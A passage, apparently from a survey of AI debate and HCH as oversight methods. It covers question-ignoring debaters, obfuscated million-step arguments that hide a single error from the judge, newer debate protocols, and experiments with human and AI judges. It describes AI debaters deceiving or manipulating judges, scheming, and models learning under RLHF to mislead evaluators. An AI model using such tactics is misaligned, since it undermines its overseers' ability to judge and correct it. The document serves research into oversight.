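Collman lists several ways to keep debaters to the question and doubts that most of them would work.

One fix is to make sure the output can't affect anything. When a human judges a debate, the trainers use the verdict and throw away the answer. Users see an answer only when an AI model that predicts human verdicts has judged the debate. Bob can then no longer argue that his plan must win so that people will read it. But that wasn't his main argument. The debaters still learn from the verdict, so he can still ask the judge to encourage plans like his. The AI model doesn't help much either, because it predicts what a human judge would decide, even when that judge would break the rules.

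Another option is to find a judge who won't break them. Besides the objections to "Kant 2.0" described earlier, Collman mentions information hazards, which are true information that does harm when people get it. A judge who rewards the best answer to every question will do so even when the question is how to make a plague. Collman thinks a second judge, who does care about consequences, might solve this particular problem by filtering what the first one approves. He thinks choosing the judge well can make a big difference to when question-ignoring appears, but can't prevent it.

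One could also write better rules. abramdemski (2020) asked in *How should AI debate be judged?* what strategy a judge should use. Christiano suggested that if neither side has challenged a claim and there is time for N more rounds after the current one, the judge should assume that each debater could have defended every claim in an N-round debate, and answer on that basis. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, preferred that the judge give an honest opinion. In one version of her proposal, the judge states the probability p₁ that the first debater's answer is correct and the probability p₂ that the second's is. The first debater receives p₁ − p₂ and the second receives p₂ − p₁.

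This scoring handles Bob very well if the judge is honest. The judge gives "4" a probability near 1 and Bob's plan, as an answer to 2 + 2, a probability near 0, so Alice gets almost a full point and Bob loses one. But the judge knows what the numbers are for, so if he wants more plans like Bob's, he can report whatever numbers produce them. Both suggestions are about what the judge should believe or say he believes, while Collman asks whether the judge will use his verdict for some other purpose.

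### Fixed answers and an advocate for the rules

Collman expects that limiting the debaters to "yes" and "no" will solve the problem in practice. Kosoy had always pictured debate this way, with one AI assigned to argue for "yes" and the other for "no". abramdemski agreed that this greatly reduced the difficulties with an honest judge, although the debaters would no longer choose whether to tell the truth, since someone else had assigned their positions.

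Limiting debates to yes-or-no questions may help less than Collman suggests, because it restricts the answers but not the arguments. A debater on the losing side can still fill its speeches with valuable advice and ask the judge to reward it. Collman's own point that debaters would rather give new information than further support applies at every step, however long the final answer is. Users would see only a "yes" or a "no", so a debater who won this way couldn't send them a plan. But the answer might be wrong, and users would have no sign that anything unusual had happened, as they would if they got a reply about flood defences.

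People may also be tempted to rephrase open questions as yes-or-no questions. The city could ask, "Should we build whatever you think we should build?" and read the arguments to find out what that is. This recovers much of the usefulness lost through the restriction, but it also gives the debaters back the freedom to talk about something else.

Another idea is to add a third AI whose only job is to persuade the judge to follow the rules. Training this advocate would probably require a human judge who can already recognise when the rules should prevail. A simpler difficulty is that Alice already has an incentive to argue for the rules, because she loses if the judge breaks them. If a reliably persuasive argument for the rules existed, optimal debaters would know it and would choose their initial answers so that they could use it.

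Suppose the best argument for the rules persuades the judge to follow them 30 per cent of the time. If Alice answers "4" and Bob ignores the question, Alice wins three debates in ten. If she ignores it as skilfully as Bob does, she wins five in ten, so both of them will ignore it. The advocate will still persuade the judge in three debates out of ten, but neither debater will have given a direct answer for him to choose. Collman compares the advocate to a "saving throw", a last roll of the dice that might avert disaster in a role-playing game. It may be worth having, particularly when the debaters aren't playing optimally, but nobody should rely on it.

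Collman thinks that getting reliable answers from highly capable debaters probably requires a judge that isn't human. This judge would have to use debate to serve our values within fixed limits, rather than apply those values afresh to every verdict. He doesn't know how to build such a judge, but thinks there might be an approach he would trust. In *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*, Rohin Shah tells Collman that schemes of this broad kind could plausibly work even for superintelligent systems if people eventually hand the judge's role to powerful AI. That would remove the weaknesses of human judges, but people would first need a way to establish that they could trust the new judge, which is the kind of problem debate was meant to help with.

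### How sure is Collman, and of what?

Collman says he is more than 99 per cent confident that question-ignoring is an issue for optimal play when the judge is a human who cares about consequences. He is much less sure that it matters in practice, and gives 70 per cent to the combined claim that he hasn't overlooked a trivial fix and that people can't safely ignore the problem. He thinks many people are confused about what optimal debaters would do, and that this will probably cause trouble in training at some point. He doesn't claim that such debaters would be misaligned.

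Collman also set aside the more dramatic ways for debate to fail. One commenter imagined a debater putting the judge into a trance, or leaving him with no aim in life except to press the button that rewards the debater. Collman thought this much less likely when a judge sees only about a thousand characters from each debater at a time, and he wanted to show what happens when debate otherwise works.

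The high figure seems reasonable only because it covers a special case. If a judge always does what he thinks best for the world, and the debaters know exactly what that is and can convince him of it, it would be surprising if the best thing were often an answer to the question he was given. It is less certain that real judges will put consequences above their instructions, and that real debaters will have something valuable enough to make them do it. Both become more likely as debaters improve. But if users can ask for the most important information next, the advantage of volunteering it now may stay small for a long time.

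In his later comments, Collman said he expected the main disagreement to be about whether debate can help to automate alignment research safely, rather than about arbitrarily powerful systems. He doubted that debate would deal with scheming, in which an AI pretends to cooperate while pursuing its own aims. Fabien Roger, another researcher, was more hopeful about systems slightly cleverer than people, provided that training doesn't miss good behaviour because the model never tries it. He argued that even a scheming debater would have to be as convincing as possible on most questions, since training would remove less convincing behaviour. He also thought that, with enough practice as a judge, he would decide a technical question much better after hearing two far cleverer people debate it than by thinking about it alone.

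This doesn't refute the question-ignoring argument, because Bob wins by being as convincing as possible. But Roger has a more favourable case in mind, in which the debaters are only a little cleverer than the judge and the question is an important technical one. Those debaters are unlikely to know anything so much more valuable than the answer that the judge would break the rules for it.

Collman would like the argument tested but didn't know how to test it without assuming the conclusion. One could give the judges true, urgent information unrelated to the question and see whether they reward the debater who mentions it. But the information would have to be important, and judges in an experiment know that their verdicts won't save anyone.

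### From the judge to Hugh

In a comment on abramdemski's question, Christiano said that debate and HCH "seem equivalent" in the limit. If each person in HCH has a certain number of minutes, they can work out how optimal debaters would play before a judge with the same number of minutes. That judge can also judge a debate about what the HCH would answer. If this is right, one might expect HCH to ignore questions whenever debate does.

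The reasons differ between debate and HCH. A debate judge sees both answers, so only the effect on training can explain why he wouldn't choose the correct one. Hugh, at the root of the tree, sends a single output. If he answers "Paris" in the example where only "42" will save the world, nobody sees "42". He therefore has a reason to answer "42" without considering training, and the objection that people can use both answers doesn't apply to him. The case for ignoring the question is simpler in HCH than in debate, but it still requires Hugh to know something more important than the answer, and he can often include both if he has the space.

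The case for expecting manipulation is weaker for HCH than for debate. Debaters win by persuading the judge, so somebody is always looking for the judge's weaknesses. In a faithful tree, nobody gains by persuading Hugh of anything, unless one of the copies has adopted different goals or is running a search he doesn't understand. A non-answer from an ideal HCH is therefore more likely to be a sincere judgement about what the user needs to hear.

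That reassurance doesn't extend to max-HCHᴬ, whose program seeks good ratings and so benefits from persuasion, as a debater does. A rater who prefers a non-answer may be right to, or may have been fooled. Training by imitation avoids that pressure, but the trainers can face a problem like the judge's. If Hugh knows that a model will learn from what he writes, he may answer a dull question with something more important so that the model learns to do the same. The model would then ignore some questions because Hugh did, and the trainers would have to work out that reason from its outputs alone.

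## Do the rules of debate force a false argument into the open?

Irving and colleagues hoped that a liar would lose if the judge kept to the rules and gave the win to whichever debater was right about the question. An argument for a false conclusion must contain at least one false step. An opponent who keeps asking about that step should eventually reach something simple enough for the judge to check.

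Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes. There are 25 primes below 100, but suppose Alice says there are 26. The rules make her say how many are in each half of the range, and her two numbers have to add up to 26. The true numbers are 15 below 50 and 10 above it, so at least one of hers is wrong. If she says 15 and 11, Bob points to the upper half, and she has to split that half the same way. After about seven rounds she is claiming that a single number, perhaps 99, is prime, and the judge only has to notice that it is 9 × 11. A range of a billion numbers would take about thirty rounds.

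A long proof works similarly. If Alice says the first mistake in Bob's proof is at Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, she has accepted everything before it. She can't object to an earlier lemma when Bob shows that this one follows, so the judge can skip most of the proof and check one inference.

### What the PSPACE result assumes

Irving and colleagues also prove a theorem about PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A polynomial amount grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or cube. The theorem is that, for any such problem, one can choose a judge who works in polynomial time such that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements gives the right answer.

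To see where this comes from, let H be the judge's procedure and q the question. A judge who works alone computes H(q). If Alice may offer a piece of evidence x, the answer is yes when

∃x. H(q, x)

which means that there is some x that makes the judge say yes. This gives the class NP, problems whose solutions are easy to check once somebody has found them. If Bob may reply with y, the answer is yes when

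∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y)

so Alice now needs a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further statement adds another ∃ or ∀, and letting their number grow with the question gives PSPACE. The class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves, which most computer scientists believe is far beyond anything a judge could check from a single piece of evidence.

According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), any problem that debate can decide requires few steps from the judge. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds only a fixed number of steps.

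But the theorem lets us choose a judge to suit the problem, and that judge is an algorithm that never makes mistakes. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting game, Bob has to count the primes himself to know which of Alice's two numbers is wrong, and no computer could do that for a range of 10³⁰⁰ numbers. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

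PSPACE can also be defined by a procedure that calls itself to a polynomial depth, much as the tree does in HCH. This fits Christiano's remark that debate and HCH seem equivalent in the limit. Both depend on factored cognition, the assumption that hard questions break into parts that people can judge. A commenter on Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* distinguishes a strong and a weak version of this assumption. HCH needs the strong version, which says that Hugh can find a useful way to split the question himself. Debate needs only the weak version, which says that some split exists that he could check if somebody showed it to him. In the transit example, Hugh has to think of asking about maintenance costs, whereas a debate judge only has to agree that the total follows from the parts. Debate therefore relies less on the person and more on the AI debaters, who have to find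 the parts.

### True facts, badly chosen

A judge can also go wrong when every statement is true, if there isn't time to hear every relevant fact. Kovařík and Carey study this in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* with a model called feature debate. In the model, the world is a long list of features, and the debate is about some quantity that depends on them. On each turn, a debater reveals the value of one feature and can't lie about it. The judge estimates the quantity by averaging it over all the worlds that fit what the debaters have revealed. The paper measures a debate by how accurate the most persuasive answer is.

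Suppose six facts bear on whether the city should choose design A, each counting as +1 or −1. The judge starts out thinking each fact is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Four are +1 and two are −1, so the true total is +2. If each debater has two turns, Alice reveals two of the favourable facts and Bob reveals both unfavourable ones. The judge's estimate is then 0, a tie, even though A is better. Three turns each would be enough to reveal all six facts, but Bob has none left that help him, so he repeats an old one. Alice reveals her third, and the judge's final estimate is +1 instead of +2.

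*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* argues that even a model this simple captures debaters' incentives to stall and to confuse the judge. How much harm these incentives do depends on the question. When the considerations are separate pieces of evidence that add up, as here, each extra turn brings the judge's estimate closer to the truth or at least can't move it far. But if the question is whether the number of favourable considerations is even, the estimate stays at 50 per cent until somebody reveals the last consideration, and a debater who expects to lose can keep it there by refusing to do so.

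The truthful report of A's eleven breakdowns misleads in the same way. More debate time helps against this kind of deception, but it helps much less against a long argument whose flaw neither debater can find.

### A million steps and one mistake

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes testing debate on people and revising the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a way around them. For example, a debater could say something ambiguous and later settle on whichever meaning was convenient. They fixed this with cross-examination, in which the rules save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement and let the opponent question that copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't adjust its story. The rules also let the opponent challenge whether a set of true claims really supports the answer, which deals with the eleven breakdowns.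 Cross-examination also extended the theory beyond PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose shortest proofs are exponentially long.

The researchers found no fix for obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know that the conclusion of such an argument is false, so the argument must contain an error, but neither can find it. The researchers' recipe for building one is to support the false answer with a related claim that has about an even chance of being true, then support that claim in the same way, and so on.

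A version in formal logic shows why this works. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F, that design A will cost less than B over fifty years. Both debaters know from long experience that F is false. Alice picks a statement P that neither of them can settle, such as that the rock under the river is sound, and argues in two steps:

1. P is true.
2. P implies F.

In logic, "P implies F" is false only when P is true and F is false. So exactly one of the two steps is wrong, the second if P is true and the first if it isn't. To know which, Bob would have to know about the rock.

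When Bob asks her to justify the steps, she brings in two more statements that nobody can settle, Q and R. She supports "P is true" with "Q implies P" and "(Q implies P) implies P". She supports "P implies F" in the same way, using R. There are now four steps, and still only one is false.

| The facts | The only false step |
|---|---|
| P false, Q true | Q implies P |
| P false, Q false | (Q implies P) implies P |
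| P true, R true | R implies (P implies F) |
| P true, R false | (R implies (P implies F)) implies (P implies F) |

Every round doubles the number of steps and leaves exactly one error. After twenty rounds there are 1,048,576 steps. If the judge checks 10,000 of them at random, the chance of finding the error is under one per cent.

Barnes and Christiano report that they could build arguments with the same property in ordinary language, without steps so artificial that a judge might get suspicious. They say they could do this for all the physics questions they had been studying, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string.

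Alice is deceiving the judge, because she chose the argument to make the judge believe F. Yet she can do this without making any single statement she thinks is false. She thinks each of the million steps is 99.9999 per cent likely to be true, so a perfect lie detector that tested her on one step at a time would find nothing.

### "There is a flaw somewhere"

Bob's only honest reply is that there is a flaw somewhere and he doesn't know where. But a dishonest Bob can say the same about a sound argument. If Alice gives a correct proof with a million necessary steps, he can say that one of them must be wrong but he can't tell which.

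Checking steps barely helps the judge tell the two arguments apart, because every step of the sound argument is right and so is almost every step of the obfuscated one. If the judge initially thinks the two equally likely and checks 10,000 of the 1,048,576 steps without finding an error, the probability that the argument is obfuscated falls only from 50 per cent to 49.8 per cent.

Real judges aren't completely sure of small steps either, which makes things worse. Barnes and Christiano laid out one honest argument and had about 30 claims after expanding less than half of the tree. A judge who is 99 per cent sure of each of 30 independent claims should be only about 74 per cent sure that all of them are true. Barnes and Christiano say the judge would have needed at least that much confidence in many places to favour the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

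Sometimes the honest debater has a better reply. RSA-2048, for example, is a 617-digit number that nobody is publicly known to have factored, but a quick test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater can still argue that it has no factor below some number X and none above X, and an honest one can't say which half is wrong without coming much closer to factoring it. Barnes and Christiano use this as a simple illustration and don't expect it to fool a judge. The honest debater can explain that a mistake in the proof behind the test would be far easier to find than a factor, so the opponent's failure to find a mistake is good evidence that the proof is right.

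That reply works only if the judge can follow the reason. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may feel that one approach to a new problem will get messy and another won't. This feeling may be excellent evidence, but the physicist can't turn it into steps for a layperson to check. A commenter suggested that the honest debater start a new debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. The response was that this is the obvious next move but it runs into the same difficulty, because the reasons for suspicion are often intuitions like the physicist's.

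Barnes and Christiano conclude that when the debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust only what those debaters could verify in full. In complexity theory terms, this reduces debate from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems for which someone can write a proof of reasonable length that a quick check, possibly using random numbers, can confirm. They originally hoped that debaters could show an enormous argument was sound by exploring only small parts of it. They now think that works only if the argument is small, or robust enough that a wrong conclusion would require many errors.

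The same problem affects iterated amplification. According to a reply under their post, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a set of subquestions that the model doesn't know how to answer. Telling a set that leads to a wrong answer from one that leads to a right answer can require unpacking the whole tree. The ideal ten-level tree could check a million steps one by one, but a trained model doesn't run the tree, so nobody checks them.

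In a later comment, Barnes was somewhat more hopeful. An obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error thinly over many steps. That is easy with factors of large numbers, but it may often be hard in other subjects, and people may be able to recognise which ones. Nobody has shown either of these yet.

### Rewarding a debater who gives up

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski tries to do without full decomposition. He assumes that every bad proposal has a "defeater", an explanation of why it is bad, and that every bad defeater has a defeater of its own. The judge only has to say whether each new statement defeats the last one, rather than break the question into parts.

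In his example, somebody asks what to do with a $100 bill. One AI proposes buying a kitten. The other objects that the person might have to move somewhere that doesn't allow pets, and suggests doughnuts for the office. The judge finds this convincing, so the objector gains 1 point and the first AI loses 2. The first AI then replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts. The judge agrees, so the scoring is reversed. The debate can stop at random after each turn, and either side can concede.

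Demski chose a loss of 2 to make conceding attractive. If a debater makes an objection that the judge accepts, and the opponent then has a chance r of defeating it, the debater's expected score from this exchange is about

1 − 2r

so objecting pays only if r is below one half. If the loss were 1, the expected score would be 1 − r, and a debater would gain by telling a lie that the opponent exposes nine times in ten.

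Kovařík argued for keeping debates strictly competitive. He imagined a debater who notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise their chance of winning by 5 per cent but carry a 10 per cent risk of confusing the judge. If the rules punish both sides for a confused judge, the debater may keep quiet. Demski accepts that this worry also applies to his game. When both debaters can always find something convincing to say, each exchange resembles a prisoner's dilemma, and a sensible debater might concede to an opponent who is lying.

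After a discussion with Rohin Shah in the comments, Demski conceded that he hadn't given much of an argument for his scoring. If a liar can always find another convincing reply, the judge can't tell honest play from dishonest play under any scoring. Assuming that every bad argument has a defeater doesn't deal with obfuscation either. Pointing at the wrong step among Alice's million would defeat her argument, but neither debater can find that step.

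### Writing the whole argument down

One way to stop Alice from hiding an error is to make her write out her whole argument before Bob replies. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses this idea in a protocol. Alice gives her answer and a complete argument for it, in steps that a person could judge. Bob reads the argument and names a step that he thinks is wrong. The judge checks that step, and if it is correct, Alice wins.

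"Doubly efficient" refers to the work of both the AI and the people. An honest debater can win with little more effort than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgements stays the same however long the problem is. If the AI drafts a legal contract, for instance, a person needs to look at only a small, fixed number of sentences, whether it has ten pages or a thousand. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras extend the result to human judgements that vary at random, and they checked their main theorem for that case with Lean, a program for verifying proofs.

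An honest Bob needs no special insight to defeat either the RSA argument or the million-step one. In the RSA example, Alice would have to write out a separate check for every possible factor, about 10³⁰⁸ of them, before the debate could start. She can't, so she loses. The million-step argument is short enough to write down, but Bob can check each step against human judgement, or a model of it, until he finds the wrong one.

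The drawback is that an honest Alice has to write everything down too. In the older kind of debate, a programmer could submit a large piece of code and explain only the function that the reviewer questioned. Under these rules, the programmer has to document in advance why every part works, in enough detail to answer any reasonable objection. If an argument splits into q parts, each of those into q more, and so on for d levels, the bottom level has qᵈ pieces. For 99 parts and five levels, that is about 9.5 billion.

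### Betting on where the error is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to short debates about long arguments. Bob now only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than find the error. Alice, the prover, then bets that one of his estimates is off.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes.
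2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims. She also says whether Bob's probability for the claim was too low, too high or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A computer draws a set of answers at random from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply about the claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
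5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. At the bottom, the judge decides the last claim, and this decision replaces the random draw.

Alice's reward at each level is

a × (m − p) ÷ ρᵏ

where a is +1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 otherwise. The result m is 1 for yes and 0 for no, p is Bob's earlier estimate, k is the number of levels still to go, and ρ (rho) is a number that describes how delicate the argument is. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. She also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's first estimate matches her answer.

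Suppose Alice truthfully says that design A costs more to build, and Bob dishonestly gives this a probability of 20 per cent. She says "too low". If Bob's estimates for the subclaims imply 90 per cent, she gains 0.7 on average, before the division by ρᵏ. If he keeps his estimates consistent with 20 per cent, at least one subclaim must have too low a probability, and Alice continues with that one. Eventually either Bob contradicts himself or the judge contradicts him. Because the rewards grow by a factor of ρ at each level, Bob loses more by being caught late than he gained earlier.

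Now suppose Alice is lying and uses an obfuscated argument with four subclaims, exactly one of which is false. Bob says that the main claim is false and that each subclaim has a 75 per cent chance of being true. These estimates fit together, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them. She picks a subclaim and says that 75 per cent is too low. If she can't tell which one is false, she is right three times in four and gains 0.25, and wrong one time in four and loses 0.75:

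0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

To make a profit, she would have to know where the error is. Bob doesn't have to know.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for each side. If Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim and has an argument that isn't too delicate, then with d levels she can expect at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does. If she sometimes gives wrong answers, there is a way for Bob to hold her average to at most

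c/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where c is the share of questions she answers correctly and η (eta) is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computing power. So if she is right on 70 per cent of questions, she can expect about 70 per cent of what an honest Alice gets.

"Not too delicate" has an exact meaning. Suppose that each subclaim has at most a chance ε (epsilon) of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε, however the errors are correlated. The paper's example is a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all studies would have to switch, which is a quarter of those in favour, so ρ = 4. If the conclusion needs every one of q subclaims to be true, a single error overturns it, so ρ = q.

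A delicate argument doesn't help a liar, because Bob can keep Alice's reward low whether or not the argument is stable. But an honest Alice who has only a delicate argument will lose. For example, a sound argument could have the same shape as the million-step one, splitting in two at each of twenty levels, with both halves always necessary. Then ρ is 2, and the reward she can count on is 1/2²¹, or about one two-millionth of a point, which is too small for any realistic amount of training to detect. The protocol still can't distinguish the sound argument from the obfuscated one, so it rejects both.

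This may be an acceptable loss in much of science and law, where many uncertain pieces of evidence support a conclusion. Long mathematical proofs are different because one false step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling such claims separately, for instance by requiring proofs that a computer can check.

The guarantee against a lying Alice is weaker than it may seem. The computation Bob needs includes a factor of q × 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is 1,536 for three and about ten billion for ten. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but it constructs that strategy using the right answers, so training would have to find one another way. The guarantee also covers only the average over many questions, so some wrong answers can still win. An earlier version of the paper contained an error in the main theorem because it defined stability with the wrong kind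 of probability. The July 2026 version corrects this.

### How much can better rules do?

Those three researchers and Brown-Cohen have since published a simpler protocol that works for the same class of arguments. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice again breaks her claim into subclaims, but now she says which are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion depends too heavily on a few subclaims, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using odds he calculates, and the debate continues with that one.

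Their example is a claim that holds if most of 99 papers support it. If Alice says that 66 do, she must be wrong about at least 17 of them for the claim to be false. Bob picks one of the 66 at random, so he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, just over a quarter, of choosing one that she is lying about. If she says that only 50 papers support the claim, being wrong about one is enough to overturn it, and Bob's chance of picking that one could be as low as 1 in 50. He can then object that her argument is too delicate.

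For other kinds of argument, Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ. He chooses the weights so that any set of errors large enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and so that the sum of all the weights, T, is as small as possible. He then picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/T. If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she got wrong are such a set, so he has at least a 1/T chance of picking one. With the 66 papers, each weight is 1/17 and T is about 3.9. Mathematicians call T the fractional block sensitivity, and it equals ρ in the earlier definition of stability.

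At each level, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of keeping the debate on a false claim, so after d levels he catches Alice with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five levels, he catches her in at least one debate in 1,024 on average. About 4,700 debates would give a 99 per cent chance of catching her, whereas the full argument, with 99 subclaims at each split, has 9.5 billion pieces. The guarantee holds for every individual question, not just on average across questions. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training more stable than when Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's.

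Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, reliably finding out whether the conclusion is true takes roughly ρᵈ questions to human judgement, even if Bob is honest and can see the whole argument. The count includes questions that Bob asks while preparing, so the limit also applies to doubly-efficient debate, which puts only one question to the judge. For the argument with a million necessary steps, ρᵈ is 2²⁰, so somebody has to check about a million steps.

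The proof treats human judgement as a black box that gives answers but can't be inspected. Mathematicians have found much stronger ways to check long computations when they can use the computation's structure. Li and colleagues think this is unlikely to work for people, since one would in effect have to "read the code" of a person's judgement.

They see more hope in making better use of Bob. In their protocol he does some arithmetic and makes a random choice, though he may know as much about the subject as Alice. Such a Bob probably adds nothing that the judge's own software couldn't. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) shows that when the honest opponent's job is computationally easy, a debate can be reduced to an argument given by a single AI, with the same guarantees. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) accordingly drops the second debater and looks for protocols in which one AI proves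 its answers to a checker that can consult human judgement. A cleverer Bob might recognise a suspicious argument from experience, as the physicist does, but no theorem yet shows how he could pass that knowledge on to a judge who lacks it.

The protocols also treat the judge's answer to the last small question as the truth, allowing only for some random variation. If people consistently get a certain kind of small question wrong, Alice can steer the debate towards such questions and win with a false answer, even if every rule works as intended. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list these systematic errors among the problems their protocol leaves open.

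## What have experiments with judges and decomposed questions found?

Experiments with real judges can show how often such systematic errors let a false answer win, and how much an opponent helps the judge. Most compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer unopposed.

### Split questions and hidden texts

Ought, a research non-profit, ran early experiments on factored cognition in which people split questions into parts for other people to answer. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) described how many real tasks can be split this way as an open question. That project trained a model to summarise books through a tree of smaller tasks, and concluded that the method can be practical for long documents. But books are unusually easy to split, because a program can cut them into passages. The model only has to learn to write summaries,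 whereas Hugh has to think of the right subquestions.

OpenAI's debates between people had by then run into obfuscated arguments. Many later experiments used a simpler set-up, in which the debaters have read a long story and the judge hasn't. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that short debates about such stories didn't help judges at first, but that Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate beat consultancy. Khan and colleagues got the same result with AI debaters in 2024. Judges in their experiments became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) then found that training a model to debate against itself also made the judge more accurate.

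These results may depend heavily on the story being hidden from the judge. A debater who quotes the right passage gives the judge information he couldn't have found himself, however good or bad the rest of the argument is. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tried questions where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, and there debate didn't consistently beat a judge who answered alone. Most people who would use HCH are in this second position, able to read the question but not to work out the answer.

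### When the judge can see everything

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this harder case in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One AI model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic agrees or disagrees and explains why, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. Neither debater has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. The judge is scored on macro-F1, the average of how well it identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones.

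| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) |

Where debate helped, it was mostly because judges accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Elasky and colleagues think this happens only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the last two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had a critic's opinion to summarise.

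Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), which adds mathematics problems, the same researchers give a different condition, that the judge has to be above a certain level of ability. If so, the gap between debaters and judge may matter less than whether the judge can follow the argument at all.

Almost all of the effect in these experiments came from a single critique, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. The theorems' power depends on long debates, so the experiments give little evidence for that part of the theory.

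Carro and colleagues asked 507 human judges about ten little-known subjects in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the judges began with a false general belief about their subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers to a more specific question, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The share of judges who chose the right answer rose from 41.3 per cent before reading the debate to 57.6 per cent afterwards. Consultancy didn't help; accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

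The improvement under debate is statistically significant, but part of it reflects low accuracy at the start. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, and 92 people tossing coins would score at least 57.6 per cent about one time in eleven. Combining judges worked better. When the researchers grouped judges and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

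*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also found that debate improved accuracy, by 4 to 10 per cent compared with consultancy. Its human judges held either mainstream or sceptical views and assessed claims about COVID-19 and climate change. AI judges with human-like personas were 78.5 per cent accurate, compared with 70.1 per cent for people and 69.8 per cent for AI judges without personas.

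The AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested were much less dependable. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent after reading the debates, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers also instructed some judges to hold a false belief. Claude Sonnet 4, given this instruction, was right 13 per cent of the time before a debate and 8 per cent afterwards. A lone consultant raised its accuracy from 11 to 21 per cent, but lowered the accuracy of judges with true beliefs from 92 to 75 per cent. Hearing both sides seems to have helped these judges keep their initial beliefs.

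### A panel of copies

The inspectors in Udell's design are copies of the workers they inspect, so they may have the same blind spots. Carro and colleagues provide some evidence about this from panels of AI judges that discussed their verdicts after a debate.

Some panels had seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and the researchers gave some copies a true belief and others a false one. Copies in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 per cent of the time, but a wrong answer only 8.6 per cent of the time. The pattern reversed in panels drawn from five different models, where those in the minority gave up a right answer 11.1 per cent of the time and a wrong answer 27.8 per cent of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed panels from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. The accuracy of the panels of copies fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent, a drop that could be chance.

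The mixed panels also had varied personas and were more accurate to begin with, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference. Still, the difference supports Udell's guess that a varied group would resist bad ideas better than many copies of one man. Making three copies discuss a question until they agreed was worse than letting them vote, and cut their accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent. In a tree, counting the inspectors' separate votes, as Christiano's design does, would probably work better than having them talk until they agree.

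### What happens when debaters train to win

A model that has never been trained to win debates may not have found its judge's weaknesses. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied the effects of training on approval without an opponent. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for output that people rate highly. When the reward was an imperfect measure of quality, models learned to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong.

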